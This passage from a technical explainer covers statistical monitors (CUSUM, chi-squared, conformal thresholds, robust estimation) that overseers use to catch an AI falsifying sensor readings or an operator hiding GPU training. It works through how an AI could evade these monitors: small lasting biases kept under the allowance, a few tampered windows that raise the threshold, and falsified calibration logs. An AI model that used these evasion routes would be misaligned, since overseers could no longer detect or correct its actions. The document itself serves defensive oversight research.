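| CUSUM (cumulative sum) | A running total of residuals, less an allowance, exceeds a threshold | A known noise distribution, and independence from one test to the next |
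| Empirical quantile or conformal p-value | Few reference scores are as large as the new one | Untampered readings behave like the reference readings |

### A multiple of the standard error

If the noise is normal, the false-alarm rate depends only on *k*.

| Tolerance | False alarms at one test a minute | Outflow error that triggers an alarm half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors (2 watts) | 66 a day | 0.5 litres per minute |
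| 3 standard errors | 4 a day | 0.75 litres per minute |
| 4 standard errors | One in 11 days | 1 litre per minute |
| 5 standard errors | One in about 3 years | 1.25 litres per minute |

The last column gives the false outflow that puts the average residual at the tolerance. Noise then pushes half the residuals over the tolerance, so an AI has to keep the false outflow well below this figure to avoid alarms.

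In this table, widening the tolerance from three standard errors to five removes nearly all the false alarms, while the error in the last column grows by only two-thirds. But the false-alarm figure for five standard errors depends on the extreme tail of the noise, which the overseers can hardly check, since they would expect to wait three years for one residual that large. If they know only the standard deviation of the noise, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 1/*k*² of the residuals lie beyond *k* standard deviations. At three standard deviations that is 11%, or up to 160 false alarms a day instead of 4. Real noise is seldom that bad, but a pump that sometimes draws a surge of current could easily cause several times as many alarms as the normal distribution predicts.

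### Several residuals at once

Suppose the overseers also compare the level gauge with the mass balance, so that each test has two residuals. If both are 2.5 standard errors from zero, neither exceeds a tolerance of three, although it is unusual for both to be so large at once. The chi-squared test combines them into

*z* = *r*ᵀ *K*⁻¹ *r*,

where *r* is the list of residuals and *K* is their covariance matrix, which records how large each one usually is and how they vary together. For independent residuals, *z* is the sum of their squares after each has been divided by its standard error, which here gives 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5.

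*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) gives the threshold for any number of residuals and any false-alarm rate. For two residuals, the threshold is 4.6 at a false-alarm rate of 10% and 9.2 at 1%. At 0.27%, the rate of the three-standard-error rule, it is 11.8, so the score of 12.5 raises an alarm. Combining even two residuals can hide a single large one. A residual of 3.2 standard errors would fail the three-standard-error rule on its own, but combined with a residual of zero it scores 10.2 and raises no alarm.

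Correlation between residuals can greatly change the score. Both relationships use the outflow meter, so when that meter reads slightly high, the level residual rises and the power residual falls. If their correlation is −0.8, residuals of +2.5 and −2.5 give a score of 6.9, while two residuals of +2.5 give 62.5. An overseer who treated the residuals as independent would get 12.5 in both cases.

Taking the correlation into account makes it harder to detect when the AI falsifies the outflow meter itself. The false reading moves the two residuals in opposite directions, as an ordinary error in that meter does, and the test allows for this pattern. Calibrating the outflow meter more accurately would help by reducing the shared error that the test has to allow for.

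### Adding up small residuals

The rules so far judge each moment separately, so a small false reading can pass thousands of times in a row. CUSUM keeps a running total instead. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais (2019), in *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the form

*S* = max(0, *S* + |*r*| − δ),

which updates the total *S* after each reading. An alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a threshold, and the total then restarts from zero. The allowance δ has to be larger than the average size of an untampered residual, because otherwise *S* would keep growing without any tampering.

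For the pump's power readings, the average size of a residual is 0.8 watts. Suppose the overseers set δ to 1 watt and the threshold to 10. Without tampering, the total tends to fall back towards zero, and if the noise is normal and independent, a false alarm occurs roughly every two or three months. If the AI reports an outflow 0.4 litres per minute too low, this adds 1.6 watts to every residual. Their average size rises to about 1.65 watts, so the total grows by 0.65 watts a minute and triggers an alarm after about 15 minutes.

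A rule based on single readings would need a tolerance of about 4.4 watts to have equally few false alarms, and would then take about seven hours on average to detect the same tampering. A three-watt tolerance would cut the detection time to about 12 minutes but cause four false alarms a day.

The comparison is less favourable if the noise is not independent, because CUSUM accumulates an offset whether or not tampering caused it. An offset of 2 watts, typical of the variation between the pump's calibration sessions, would trigger the alarm in about ten minutes. Overseers therefore have to remove such offsets by recalibrating, or include them in the allowance and accept that equally large falsifications will go undetected.

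Chamanbaz and colleagues note that people usually choose the threshold through extensive simulation, because too small a threshold causes frequent false alarms and too large a threshold lets attacks pass. Murguia and Ruths apply CUSUM to the chi-squared score and approximate the false-alarm rate numerically, because no exact formula is available. In simulations, the rate was 1.8 to 2.0% when they aimed for 2%, and about 20% when they aimed for 25%.

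### Ranking a score against the reference data

Overseers who don't trust the normal distribution can use their threshold set directly. To allow 5% false alarms, they sort its scores and put the threshold where 5% of them lie above it. This is an empirical quantile. A conformal p-value makes the same comparison in a form that remains accurate for small reference sets:

*p* = (1 + number of reference scores at least as large) / (*n* + 1),

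where *n* is the number of reference scores. The rule raises an alarm when *p* is at or below the chosen rate.

If one of 199 reference scores is at least as large as the new score, *p* is (1 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 2/200, or 1%. If the new reading comes from the same source as the reference readings, its score is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 200, so it lands in the top two 1% of the time. The added ones count the new reading itself and prevent a p-value of zero, which no finite set of readings could justify.

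With *n* reference scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so an alarm at the 1% level needs at least 99 scores. With 98, the smallest p-value is 1/99, slightly above 1%, so the check can never raise an alarm, however large the residual.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that the method requires exchangeability but no particular distribution. Exchangeability means that, without tampering, every ordering of the reference scores and the new score would be equally likely. Successive sensor readings often violate this because each reading tends to resemble the one before it. The overseers also have to fix the scoring formula before they look at the threshold set, which is another reason to keep that set separate from the fit set. Tampered readings in the threshold set can raise the threshold and let similar tampering pass.

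The promised rate is also an average over all the threshold sets the overseers might have collected. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) stresses that the rate need not hold for the one set they have, or for every subgroup of readings. For example, if the tank is nearly empty a fifth of the time, a check with an overall rate of 1% could have a rate of 5% during that time and zero otherwise.

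If an alarm is raised only above the largest of 99 independent reference scores, there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 1%. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates that 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1% requires at least 299 scores, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. With 150 scores, the lowest upper limit on the rate at this confidence is 1.98%.

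Deng tested such thresholds on photographs of factory products, using 150 sound items to set a 10% limit on false alarms. On one dataset, average false-alarm rates on new sound items were between 4.8 and 6.8%. On another, one run reached 12.3%, which can happen occasionally because the guarantee holds only 95% of the time. Detection varied much more. Across three random splits of the data, one detector ranked defective items above sound ones about equally well, but the share of defects above the threshold ranged from 46 to 88%. An overseer with a few hundred reference readings should therefore test detection with staged violations as well as check the false-alarm rate.

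A monitor can also accumulate conformal p-values, which combines the advantages of the last two rules. In one version described by Hennhöfer and colleagues, a running product starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by 0.5/√*p*. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, larger ones shrink it, and six in a row at 0.05 raise it to 125. If the alarm goes off when the product reaches 100, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. The guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones, and reusing one fixed reference set does not ensure this.

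### How many alarms are false

A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but at one test a minute it means about 14 false alarms a day. The overseers can reduce this by requiring violations in at least three of five successive one-minute windows. If the windows are independent, the chance of this without tampering is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.00001,

or about one false alarm in 70 days.

Windows are rarely independent. Suppose patches of warm air disturb the sensor for ten minutes at a time. The same 14 violations a day then arrive in one or two unbroken runs, each of which satisfies the three-of-five rule. The overseers get about 1.4 false alarms a day, a hundred times the calculated rate. The rule also misses any tampering that affects only one or two windows.

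Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied this rule to readings from a current probe on an NVIDIA H200, an AI chip. As in earlier proposals for power meters, the operator declares what the chip is doing and an outside instrument checks the declaration. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of 340 five-second windows of declared work scored above it, then monitored the chip for a day, with a new window starting every second. The check detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

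This result is limited evidence about the false-alarm rate because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours. The check raised no alarms during the 0.475 hours in which the chip was generating text, but at 95% confidence that is compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. This limit is approximate because overlapping windows share most of their data and false alarms tend to cluster.

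The false-alarm rate for single windows was also below the intended 5%, at 0.6% for text generation and 0.1% for idling on the test day. The idle readings in the threshold set had unusually high scores, and 9% of them exceeded the threshold they had helped to set. These scores raised the threshold, which reduced false alarms but left more room for hidden work. When Kimpson resampled the calibration runs, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. The hidden run that most resembled declared work had scores as low as 0.658, so the check worked, but with a small margin.

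The share of alarms that are real depends partly on how common tampering is, so overseers can't work it out from the false-alarm rate alone, even if they know that rate exactly. Suppose tampering affects one window in 10,000, and the check flags 90% of tampered windows and 1% of the others. In a million windows, it flags 90 of the 100 tampered windows and 9,999 of the 999,900 untampered ones. Less than 1% of those 10,089 alarms are real.

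| False-alarm rate per window | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90% |

People who judge an alarm only by the check's accuracy commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argues that this fallacy makes the false-alarm rate the limiting factor in the performance of intrusion detection systems. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the false-alarm rate these systems need may sometimes be unattainably low. UT Austin's lecture *Intrusion Detection* warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a system or switch it off.

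If tampering lasts for several minutes and the windows are independent, the three-of-five rule raises the share of alarms caused by tampering to about 90%. If disturbances last ten minutes, that share stays near 1%, because a lasting disturbance satisfies the rule as easily as tampering does.

Another approach is to directly control the share of alarms that are false. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from many tests from smallest to largest. Each p-value's limit is the accepted share of false alarms times its position in the list, divided by the number of tests. The procedure finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then flags it and every smaller one. If the overseers accept 10% and review 1,440 tests at the end of a day, a single tampered minute needs a p-value of at most 0.1/1,440, which requires at least 14,399 reference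 scores. If sixty minutes are tampered with, 239 scores may be enough, because the limit for the sixtieth p-value is sixty times higher. The procedure is therefore much better suited to finding tampering that lasts an hour than tampering that lasts a minute.

### Bias that stays under the tolerance

No threshold rules out a small, lasting falsification. With the pump's CUSUM settings, an outflow error of less than about 0.18 litres per minute keeps the average size of the residual below the allowance, so the total doesn't steadily grow and only a chance run of noise would trigger an alarm. Such an error can add up to about 260 litres a day. Lowering the allowance would reduce that amount but cause more false alarms, unless the overseers also raised the threshold and accepted slower detection.

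Murguia and Ruths compare CUSUM and chi-squared detectors by finding an upper limit on the lasting error that an attacker can cause in the controller's estimate of the system without triggering an alarm. In a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the chi-squared limit was 1.28 times the CUSUM limit. With two sensors and the smallest workable allowance, their formula gives a ratio of about 1.5 at a false-alarm rate of 10% and 2.1 at 1%. They describe the ratio as at least two, but that holds only at the lower false-alarm rates in this range. CUSUM therefore has a modest advantage in these cases.

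Under CUSUM, the limit on lasting error depends on the allowance, while the alarm threshold affects only a temporary error at the start. Raising the allowance to reduce false alarms therefore weakens protection against lasting bias more than raising the threshold does.

These limits assume an attacker who knows the whole system and controls every sensor. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) points out that a real system always has some false alarms, so a sudden end to them is suspicious. If the tests are independent and 14 false alarms are expected a day, the chance of a day with none is about one in two million. But the paper also shows that such an attacker can introduce a lasting error while keeping the alarm rate exactly the same.

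A holdout that the AI can't read or alter makes this much harder, because the AI can't cancel the holdout's noise. Suppose the AI reports an outflow that is 0.25 litres per minute too low. The average residual is then 1 watt, well within the three-watt tolerance, but noise pushes residuals over the tolerance more often, so alarms rise from about 4 a day to 33. Overseers who dismiss each alarm separately could miss this increase, so they should also count the alarms.

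The overseers can choose the tolerance by starting from the harm they want to prevent. If losing 100 litres of water a day would be serious, a rule that can miss a loss of 260 litres isn't good enough, even if it hardly ever causes a false alarm. If a stricter rule would cause more alarms than the staff can investigate, the overseers need a more accurate sensor or a different relationship between sensors to check.

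A small bias can also grow. Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), in *Grounds for Suspicion*, simulated a chemical reactor whose level sensor read too low by a slowly growing amount. The chi-squared detector raised no alarm, and the reactor overflowed 34 hours after the false readings began. The detector used earlier sensor readings to predict new ones, so its predictions probably followed the bias. A separate holdout gauge would have shown the real level, and its difference from the monitored sensor would have grown with the bias. The tolerance on that difference would have to be smaller than the distance between the normal level and the top of the reactor, by enough to give operators time to act before the overflow.

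## Checking whether the calibration data were tampered with

If the AI tampers while the overseers record their reference data, the expected relationship counts that tampering as normal. Suppose the AI that runs the tank reported the outflow 2 litres per minute too low throughout the recording. The pump draws 30 watts plus 4 for each litre per minute that it really moves. At a reported flow of *m* it therefore draws 30 + 4(*m* + 2) watts, and a regression on the log gives

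*h* = 38 + 4*m*.

The residuals have the usual 1 watt of noise, so the fit looks normal. They average zero while the AI keeps under-reporting by 2 litres per minute, but if it starts to report honestly, they average −8 watts and the overseers get an alarm.

Tampering in a small part of the record can be enough. Suppose the AI under-reports by the same 2 litres per minute in only a tenth of the readings, in both the fit set and the threshold set. The fitted line rises by just 0.8 watts, but the standard deviation of the residuals grows from 1 watt to

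√(1² + 0.1 × 0.9 × 8²) = 2.6 watts,

which raises the three-sigma tolerance from 3 watts to 7.8. Tampered readings now lie 7.2 watts above the line on average, so about three-quarters of them pass. A bigger falsification would be no easier to detect, because it also widens the tolerance. If it shifts the power by *D* watts, the tampered readings average 0.9*D* above the line, and the tolerance is 3 × √(1 + 0.09*D*²), which is always slightly more. Honest readings meanwhile cause no false alarms, so the overseers see a check that appears to work very well.

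### Loud and silent failures on an AI chip

Kimpson measured this effect while checking an operator's declarations against a current probe on an NVIDIA H200. The declaration corresponds to the monitored reading, and the probe, which the operator cannot touch, corresponds to the holdout. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs, using a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts or idling. Other runs contained training, either open or hidden.

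The check uses 25 features of each five-second window, which describe the signal's shape but not its size. An isolation forest then scores how unusual each window is. It repeatedly splits the data at random places and gives a high score to any window that a few splits can isolate. The fit set held 680 windows of declared work, and the threshold set held 340 from another day, half text generation and half idling. Neither set included any training workloads.

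With this reference data, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group of hidden runs. In the day-long test, it detected 188 hidden episodes, some only five seconds long, and it still detected them all when Kimpson varied the share of reference windows above the threshold from 1 to 10%. An alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. The check was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, and the scores could not be used to distinguish such work from training.

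Kimpson then removed kinds of declared work from the reference data.

| Fit set | Threshold set | Hidden episodes | Honest idling | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | Text generation and idling | All 188 detected | One alarm in 8.35 hours | None |
| Text generation | Text generation | Alarm already on at the start of 164 | In alarm 99.97% of the time | Loud |
| Text generation | Text generation and idling | All 188 missed | No alarms | Silent |

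A loud failure raises alarms on honest work, so the overseer knows something is wrong, but a silent failure misses violations without raising those alarms, so it looks the same as success. In the last row, the fit set contains no idling, so idle windows get high scores. Idle windows are also in the threshold set, so they raise the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, which is above nearly all the training scores too.

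Neither failure involved cheating, and an engineer could easily cause the missed detections while trying to fix the false alarms. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip idles, the engineer might well add some idle readings to the threshold set. This would stop the alarms, but also nearly all detection. The safe repair is to confirm that the recording of the missing kind of work is genuine, then add it to both the fit set and the threshold set.

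### Eighteen windows in 340

Kimpson also simulated an operator who runs training while the inspectors record the threshold set, but leaves the fit set clean. Adding 18 windows of open training to the 340 honest ones reduced detection of the hidden run that most resembled declared work from 100% to zero.

The number follows from the way the threshold works. It sits where 5% of the scores in the threshold set lie above it. With 340 honest windows, that means the top 17. Training scores higher than almost all declared work, so each added training window takes one of the places at the top and pushes the threshold up through the honest scores. Once the training windows fill the whole top 5%, the threshold has reached the training scores themselves. For *k* added windows this happens when

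*k* / (340 + *k*) ≥ 0.05,

which gives *k* ≥ 17.9, or 18 windows. They last 90 seconds in all, in a recording of about half an hour.

With *n* honest windows and an accepted false-alarm rate of α, the general condition is

*k* ≥ α*n* / (1 − α).

It gives 4 windows at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 38 at 10%, as Kimpson found. A longer recording doesn't help if the same share of it is tampered with. A lower false-alarm rate makes the threshold easier to corrupt, since at 1% an operator needs only 20 seconds of tampering. Overseers who lower the rate should therefore take more care over who controls the recording.

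Contaminating the fit set mainly hides more activity of the kind that was added, whereas contaminating the threshold set hides whatever lies closest to honest work. When Kimpson added 50 windows of training to the 680 in the fit set, about 7% of the total, the check flagged no windows from a later run that used the same training method. This happened because 50 similar windows form a cluster, and random cuts take longer to separate a member of a cluster than a lone point. The check still flagged every window of a run that used another training method, and it missed the hidden run completely only when training made up 60% of the fit set.

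Neither failure caused extra alarms; the check flagged declared work less often as training entered the threshold set. A false-alarm rate far below the intended 5% could serve as a warning, but a weak one, because unusual idle readings in the threshold set had already kept the rates for single windows well below 5% even when the reference data were entirely clean.

#### Positive controls that miss the fault

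A positive control can test for a silent failure. Kimpson used open training as the control. The working check flagged 100% of it, and the check fitted without idling data flagged 0.17%, so a single control run would have exposed that fault.

The same control did not reveal the 18 windows. With that much contamination, the check still flagged at least 99.66% of open training but none of the hidden run, because the new threshold was above every window of the hidden run and below almost all the open training. Kimpson concludes that a control must be as close to the reference data as the hidden work it stands for.

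The pump example shows how an overseer might choose the size of a staged error. Suppose tampering with the threshold set has raised the tolerance from 3 watts to 7. A staged error of 3 litres per minute in the outflow reading leaves a residual of about 12 watts, which raises an alarm under either tolerance, so the overseer can't use it to tell whether the tolerance has changed. A staged error of 1 litre per minute leaves a residual of about 4 watts, which raises an alarm 84% of the time under the original tolerance and about 0.1% of the time under the raised one. If three such tests in a row raise no alarm, the overseer can be fairly sure that the tolerance is wrong, because this would happen only 0.4% of the time under the original tolerance.

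The smallest error worth staging is the smallest that would do serious harm. If the check can't reliably detect an error of that size even with clean reference data, the overseers can learn little from a missed staged error, and they need a better sensor or a longer test. They also have to keep readings from staged errors out of the reference data, because the test would otherwise contaminate the data it is meant to check.

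#### One day is not enough

A reference fitted to a single session can flag data that nobody has tampered with. In an exploratory test, Kimpson fitted a reference to ten windows from about four minutes of text generation. This reference flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of text generation from other days. The main reference, which was fitted to runs from several days, flagged 5 of 850 windows across five runs in four sessions, and each was the first window of its run. These figures come from different rules and different amounts of data, so they don't show exactly how much the extra days helped.

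Using several sessions also helps against tampering that affects only some of them. Overseers can calculate a threshold from each session and use the median. With five sessions, an AI would have to corrupt at least three to move the median beyond the range of the untampered thresholds. A session with an unusually high threshold would be worth investigating, though tampering might not be the cause, because untampered sessions also differ, as the chip's idle readings did from one day to the next.

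#### How far the result reaches

Kimpson tested one chip and one small model, with three kinds of declared work. An operator with many models and changing demand would need a much larger reference, and the study does not show how the resources needed to record it would grow. The threshold came from one run each of text generation and idling. The recording equipment also lacked a filter against high frequencies, and the resulting distortion may have been stronger than the signal in the idle windows, which largely determined the threshold.

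The simulated tampering was also fairly mild. Kimpson drew the added windows from existing training runs, whereas a real adversary would choose the most damaging ones. The operator didn't adapt the hidden runs to the detector either. So 18 windows and 7% were enough to defeat this check, but a determined operator might need less. The arithmetic behind the 18 applies to any threshold set by a quantile, provided tampered readings score above untampered ones.

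### Tolerating a corrupted minority

Robust statistical methods give nearly the right answer even if somebody has falsified part of the data. The simplest use medians instead of means. In the pump log where a tenth of the outflow readings are 2 litres per minute too low, the overseers can choose the line that leaves as many readings above it as below. They then multiply the median size of the residuals by 1.48, which gives the standard deviation if the noise is normal. The falsified readings now raise the line by 0.14 watts instead of 0.8, and the three-sigma tolerance is 3.4 watts instead of 7.8. Tampered readings lie nearly 8 watts above the line, so almost all of them raise an alarm.

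If the AI falsifies 30% of the readings, the tolerance grows to about 5.5 watts, but the residuals of the tampered readings average 7.4, so the check still catches nearly all of them. At 50% the method fails, because the log contains two equally large groups of readings, one along 30 + 4*m* and the other along 38 + 4*m*, and a median can't be used to determine which group is genuine.

With many sensors, taking a median for each one separately is no longer enough, because small errors in each can add up to a large error overall. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) proves that when more than half the data are genuine, a program can estimate a mean with an error of roughly σ, the spread of the genuine data, however many quantities there are. This works because false data that resemble the genuine data can move the estimate only a little, while false data that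 differ a lot form a separate group that the program can find and discount.

An error of roughly σ may still be too large for an overseer to accept. For the pump, σ is 1 watt, which corresponds to 0.25 litres per minute, or 360 litres a day. Robust methods work best against large falsifications. A falsification about as large as the ordinary noise blends in with it, and the guarantee limits the harm but does not reveal that anyone has tampered.

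### Choosing from a list when most of the data are false

When at most half the data are genuine, no method can be sure of picking the right answer from the data alone. Charikar and colleagues show that a method can often still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning. For example, if a fifth of the pump's readings are genuine, the rest could form four more groups of the same size, each along its own line. All five lines would fit equally well, so the list would have to include them all.

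A crude way to make such a list is to draw pairs of readings at random, since two readings at different flows determine a line. If a fifth of the readings are genuine, both readings in a pair are genuine with probability 1/25, so the overseer can expect one genuine pair among 25. Their algorithms produce far shorter lists than this when the relationship has many coefficients. The error on the best answer grows as the genuine share α shrinks, roughly as σ/√α, and is a little over 2σ when a fifth of the readings are genuine.

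A small set of verified readings can then decide between the candidates. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, and the number of verified readings it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. For the pump, suppose the log leaves two candidates, 30 + 4*m* and 38 + 4*m*. At a true flow of 6 litres per minute, they predict 54 and 62 watts. With noise of 1 watt, one reading taken while somebody weighs the outflow is enough to choose between them.

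Later work gives less reason to expect an accurate result. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced lists of low accuracy, so even the best entry, chosen using the trusted data, could have a large error. According to *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025), in typical results the error depends on the share of genuine readings and does not usually shrink with more verified readings.

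An overseer with enough verified readings should therefore fit the relationship to them directly and leave out the doubtful log. The pump's formula has only two coefficients, and a few dozen weighed readings would determine both. The old log is more useful for fitting a learned joint model with hundreds of coefficients, because the overseers can witness far fewer readings than the fit requires. Even then, the method assumes that some known share of the log is genuine. If the AI falsified every reading in the log, the correct relationship may not be on the list.

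### When contamination makes a conformal test cautious

The conformal p-value ranks a new score among the reference scores, and its promised false-alarm rate assumes that those scores are untampered. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out what happens if some are not. With *n*₀ honest and *n*₁ tampered reference scores and an intended rate of α, they show that

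false-alarm rate ≤ α − *n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1) × (1 − α − *F*),

where *F* is the average share of tampered scores that lie at or below the threshold.

Suppose the overseers have 1,000 reference scores and want a false alarm rate of 2%, and 10 of the scores come from tampering that left large residuals. All 10 lie above the threshold, so *F* is 0 and the false alarm rate is at most 2% − 10/991 × 98%, or about 1%. The threshold is set so that about 20 scores lie above it, and the tampered scores take up 10 of those places. Whenever *F* is below 1 − α, the test raises fewer false alarms than the overseers intended.

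Bashari and colleagues expect this to be the usual case if the detector is reasonably accurate and the contamination is not adversarial, and they observed it on nine datasets. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* includes a theorem with the same conclusion, which assumes that contaminated scores tend to be larger than clean ones. Replacing a clean score with a larger one can raise a new reading's p-value but cannot lower it. In that paper's simulation, contaminating 5% of the reference data cut the false-alarm rate from an intended 5% to 0.9%.

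The paper describes this as failing safe, which makes sense for physicists who fear announcing a particle that doesn't exist. The same behaviour is dangerous for an overseer looking for tampering, because the higher threshold that reduces false alarms on honest readings also makes tampered ones harder to flag. Kimpson's 18 windows score higher than honest work, which meets the theorem's condition. False alarms became rarer, as the theorem predicts, and the hidden run was no longer flagged.

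Even the limit on false alarms can fail, because the theorem doesn't apply if an adversary chooses the contamination, if the contaminated scores are low, or if the contamination enters the data that train the scoring model, as it did in Kimpson's test with the fit set. An AI might run the pump unusually smoothly during the recording so that the residuals are small. If half of the 1,000 scores are artificially low, the 20 highest all come from the other 500, and the real false-alarm rate is 4% instead of 2%. The extra false alarms would not hide tampering directly, but they may lead overseers to widen the tolerance.

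#### Removing suspicious readings

*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) explains why deleting the most suspicious readings from the threshold set doesn't restore the guarantee. The threshold is then correct for readings that would have survived the deletion, but some new honest readings would not have survived it. Suppose the reference data are clean, and the overseers delete the 5% with the largest residuals before setting a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. New readings like the deleted ones all raise alarms, as do 1% of the rest, so the real false-alarm rate is 5% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 6%.

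Deleting suspicious readings can reduce the contaminated share of the data if the measure of suspicion separates tampered readings from honest ones well. If deletion removes both at the same rate, that share does not change.

Bashari and colleagues propose that the overseers investigate the largest scores in the threshold set, as many as they can check (perhaps 50), and remove only those that turn out to be anomalous. Genuine readings stay in the set, even if they are unusual. In experiments, this restored much of the lost detection power, especially at low false-alarm rates and with few contaminated readings. The method suits a case like the 18 windows, where the tampered readings are at the top of the ranking.

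It is hard to tell afterwards whether an old sensor reading was genuine. The overseers need evidence that the AI couldn't alter, such as a maintenance worker's notes or a sealed instrument's own record. The method also can't detect tampering that has already shaped the fit. In the log that gave 38 + 4*m*, the readings with the largest residuals are just the noisiest, and investigating only those would not reveal that all the others are false too.

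### The template problem in warhead verification

Kimpson compares the reference data to the template used in nuclear arms control, where inspectors have studied the problem of a doubtful reference for decades. A treaty limiting the number of warheads would require inspectors to confirm that an object offered for dismantlement is a real warhead, without learning its secret design. One approach is to measure the object's radiation "fingerprint" and compare it with a template, a fingerprint recorded earlier from a warhead known to be genuine.

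Yan and Glaser (2015), in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, reviewed the systems laboratories have built to verify warheads. The conference version, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, calls the authenticity of the reference item the "most fundamental challenge" of the template approach. If a state supplies a fake as the reference, other fakes of the same kind will match it perfectly. The proposed solution is to choose the reference at random from the state's deployed weapons.

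*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests that inspectors make a surprise visit and take a warhead from a missile. The warhead is likely to be real because a state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent. To gain more confidence, inspectors could take warheads from several missiles and compare them.

Comparing several items helps only if some of them are genuine. If a tenth of a state's missiles carried fake warheads and inspectors picked five warheads at random, there would be a 41% chance of getting both real and fake ones, which would not match. But if every missile carried the same fake, all five would match. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories make this objection to verifying warheads by comparison alone in their review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They write that even if every item a state had ever declared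 were identical, all of them might be equivalent to "an empty container". Inspectors therefore need an independent reason to trust the reference item, and an unbroken chain of custody afterwards so that nobody can swap it.

Even a better instrument needs a reference that inspectors can trust. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a measuring circuit built from about 500 ordinary components, each large enough for inspectors to X-ray or take apart, because hidden functions are much harder to rule out in a modern microchip. In a demonstration, the circuit distinguished plates of enriched uranium, which stood in for the genuine item, from plates of depleted uranium, which stood in for a hoax. The researchers knew which plates were which. In a real inspection, as they acknowledge, trust in the reference would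 still have to come from its context, for example that it came from a randomly chosen deployed weapon.

A state needs most of its warheads to work, but an AI that tampers with a flow meter may never need accurate readings. Its overseers therefore have no exact counterpart to the deployed missile. The nearest equivalent is a period when the AI couldn't interfere, such as the weeks before anyone connected it or a day when people worked the valves by hand. Readings from such a period are easier to trust, though they may cover fewer conditions than the AI's normal operation. They also need something like a chain of custody, with a copy stored where the AI can't rewrite it.

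Another arms-control approach needs no template and instead checks attributes, which are properties that any real warhead should have, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. Yan and Glaser report that experts generally consider attributes easier to cheat than templates, because an object can meet a few thresholds without being a warhead. Attributes are still useful alongside a template because they don't depend on the reference item. Similarly, an overseer whose learned relationship might rest on false data can use a physical law as a check that doesn't depend on that data.

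### Tampering before the first reading

No analysis of the log that gave 38 + 4*m* can reveal the tampering, because the log would look exactly the same if the outflow meter had not been tampered with and the pump needed 8 watts more than the overseers thought. More readings would only make the fitted line more precise. Robust statistics requires most readings to be untampered, and producing a list of candidates requires at least some untampered readings, but this log contains none.

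*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for monitors that adjust their thresholds from unlabelled data. In some cases, harmless drift and contamination produce exactly the same stream of readings. A rule that keeps false alarms within a rate α under the drift can't then flag more than a share

κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the contaminated readings, where π is their share of the stream. If α is 1% and π is 5%, the most it can detect is 17%. The limit applies to contamination that resembles the rare extremes of normal readings, and no cleverer algorithm can exceed it without information from outside the stream.

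For the pump, that information could come from collecting the outflow in a container on a scale. If the true outflow is 8 litres per minute, the container gains 240 kilograms of water in half an hour, while the flow meter's readings add up to only 180. This works only if the AI cannot tamper with the scale. If the AI had already altered the flow meter's settings, a calibration run that only recorded the flow meter and the electricity meter again could reproduce the false relationship, even with a witness in the room.

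A physical law can provide outside information too, but only if its constants don't come from the same log. In the tank's mass balance, an outflow reading that is 2 litres per minute too low makes the level rise 30 mm less than predicted over half an hour, three times the 10 mm tolerance. But if the overseers fit the constants to the log and include an allowance for unmetered losses, as Nijsse and colleagues did for their tanks, the fit would show a steady loss of 2 litres per minute and leave no residual. The overseers could still notice the problem by checking whether the fitted loss is plausible. A tank that really leaked 2 litres per minute would lose almost 3,000 litres a day, and someone would probably have noticed the leak.

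Inspectors have to witness the whole reference recording. Kimpson advises them to make it themselves, under conditions where the operator cannot train. An inspector who left for two minutes of the half-hour recording would miss 24 windows, more than the 18 that were enough to raise the threshold above the hidden run. Automatic screening cannot yet replace witnessing. Kimpson considered using a classifier trained on other recordings to detect training in the reference data, but the version tested, which followed a method published by Gargiulo and Kulp, also labelled all the honest prompt reading as training.

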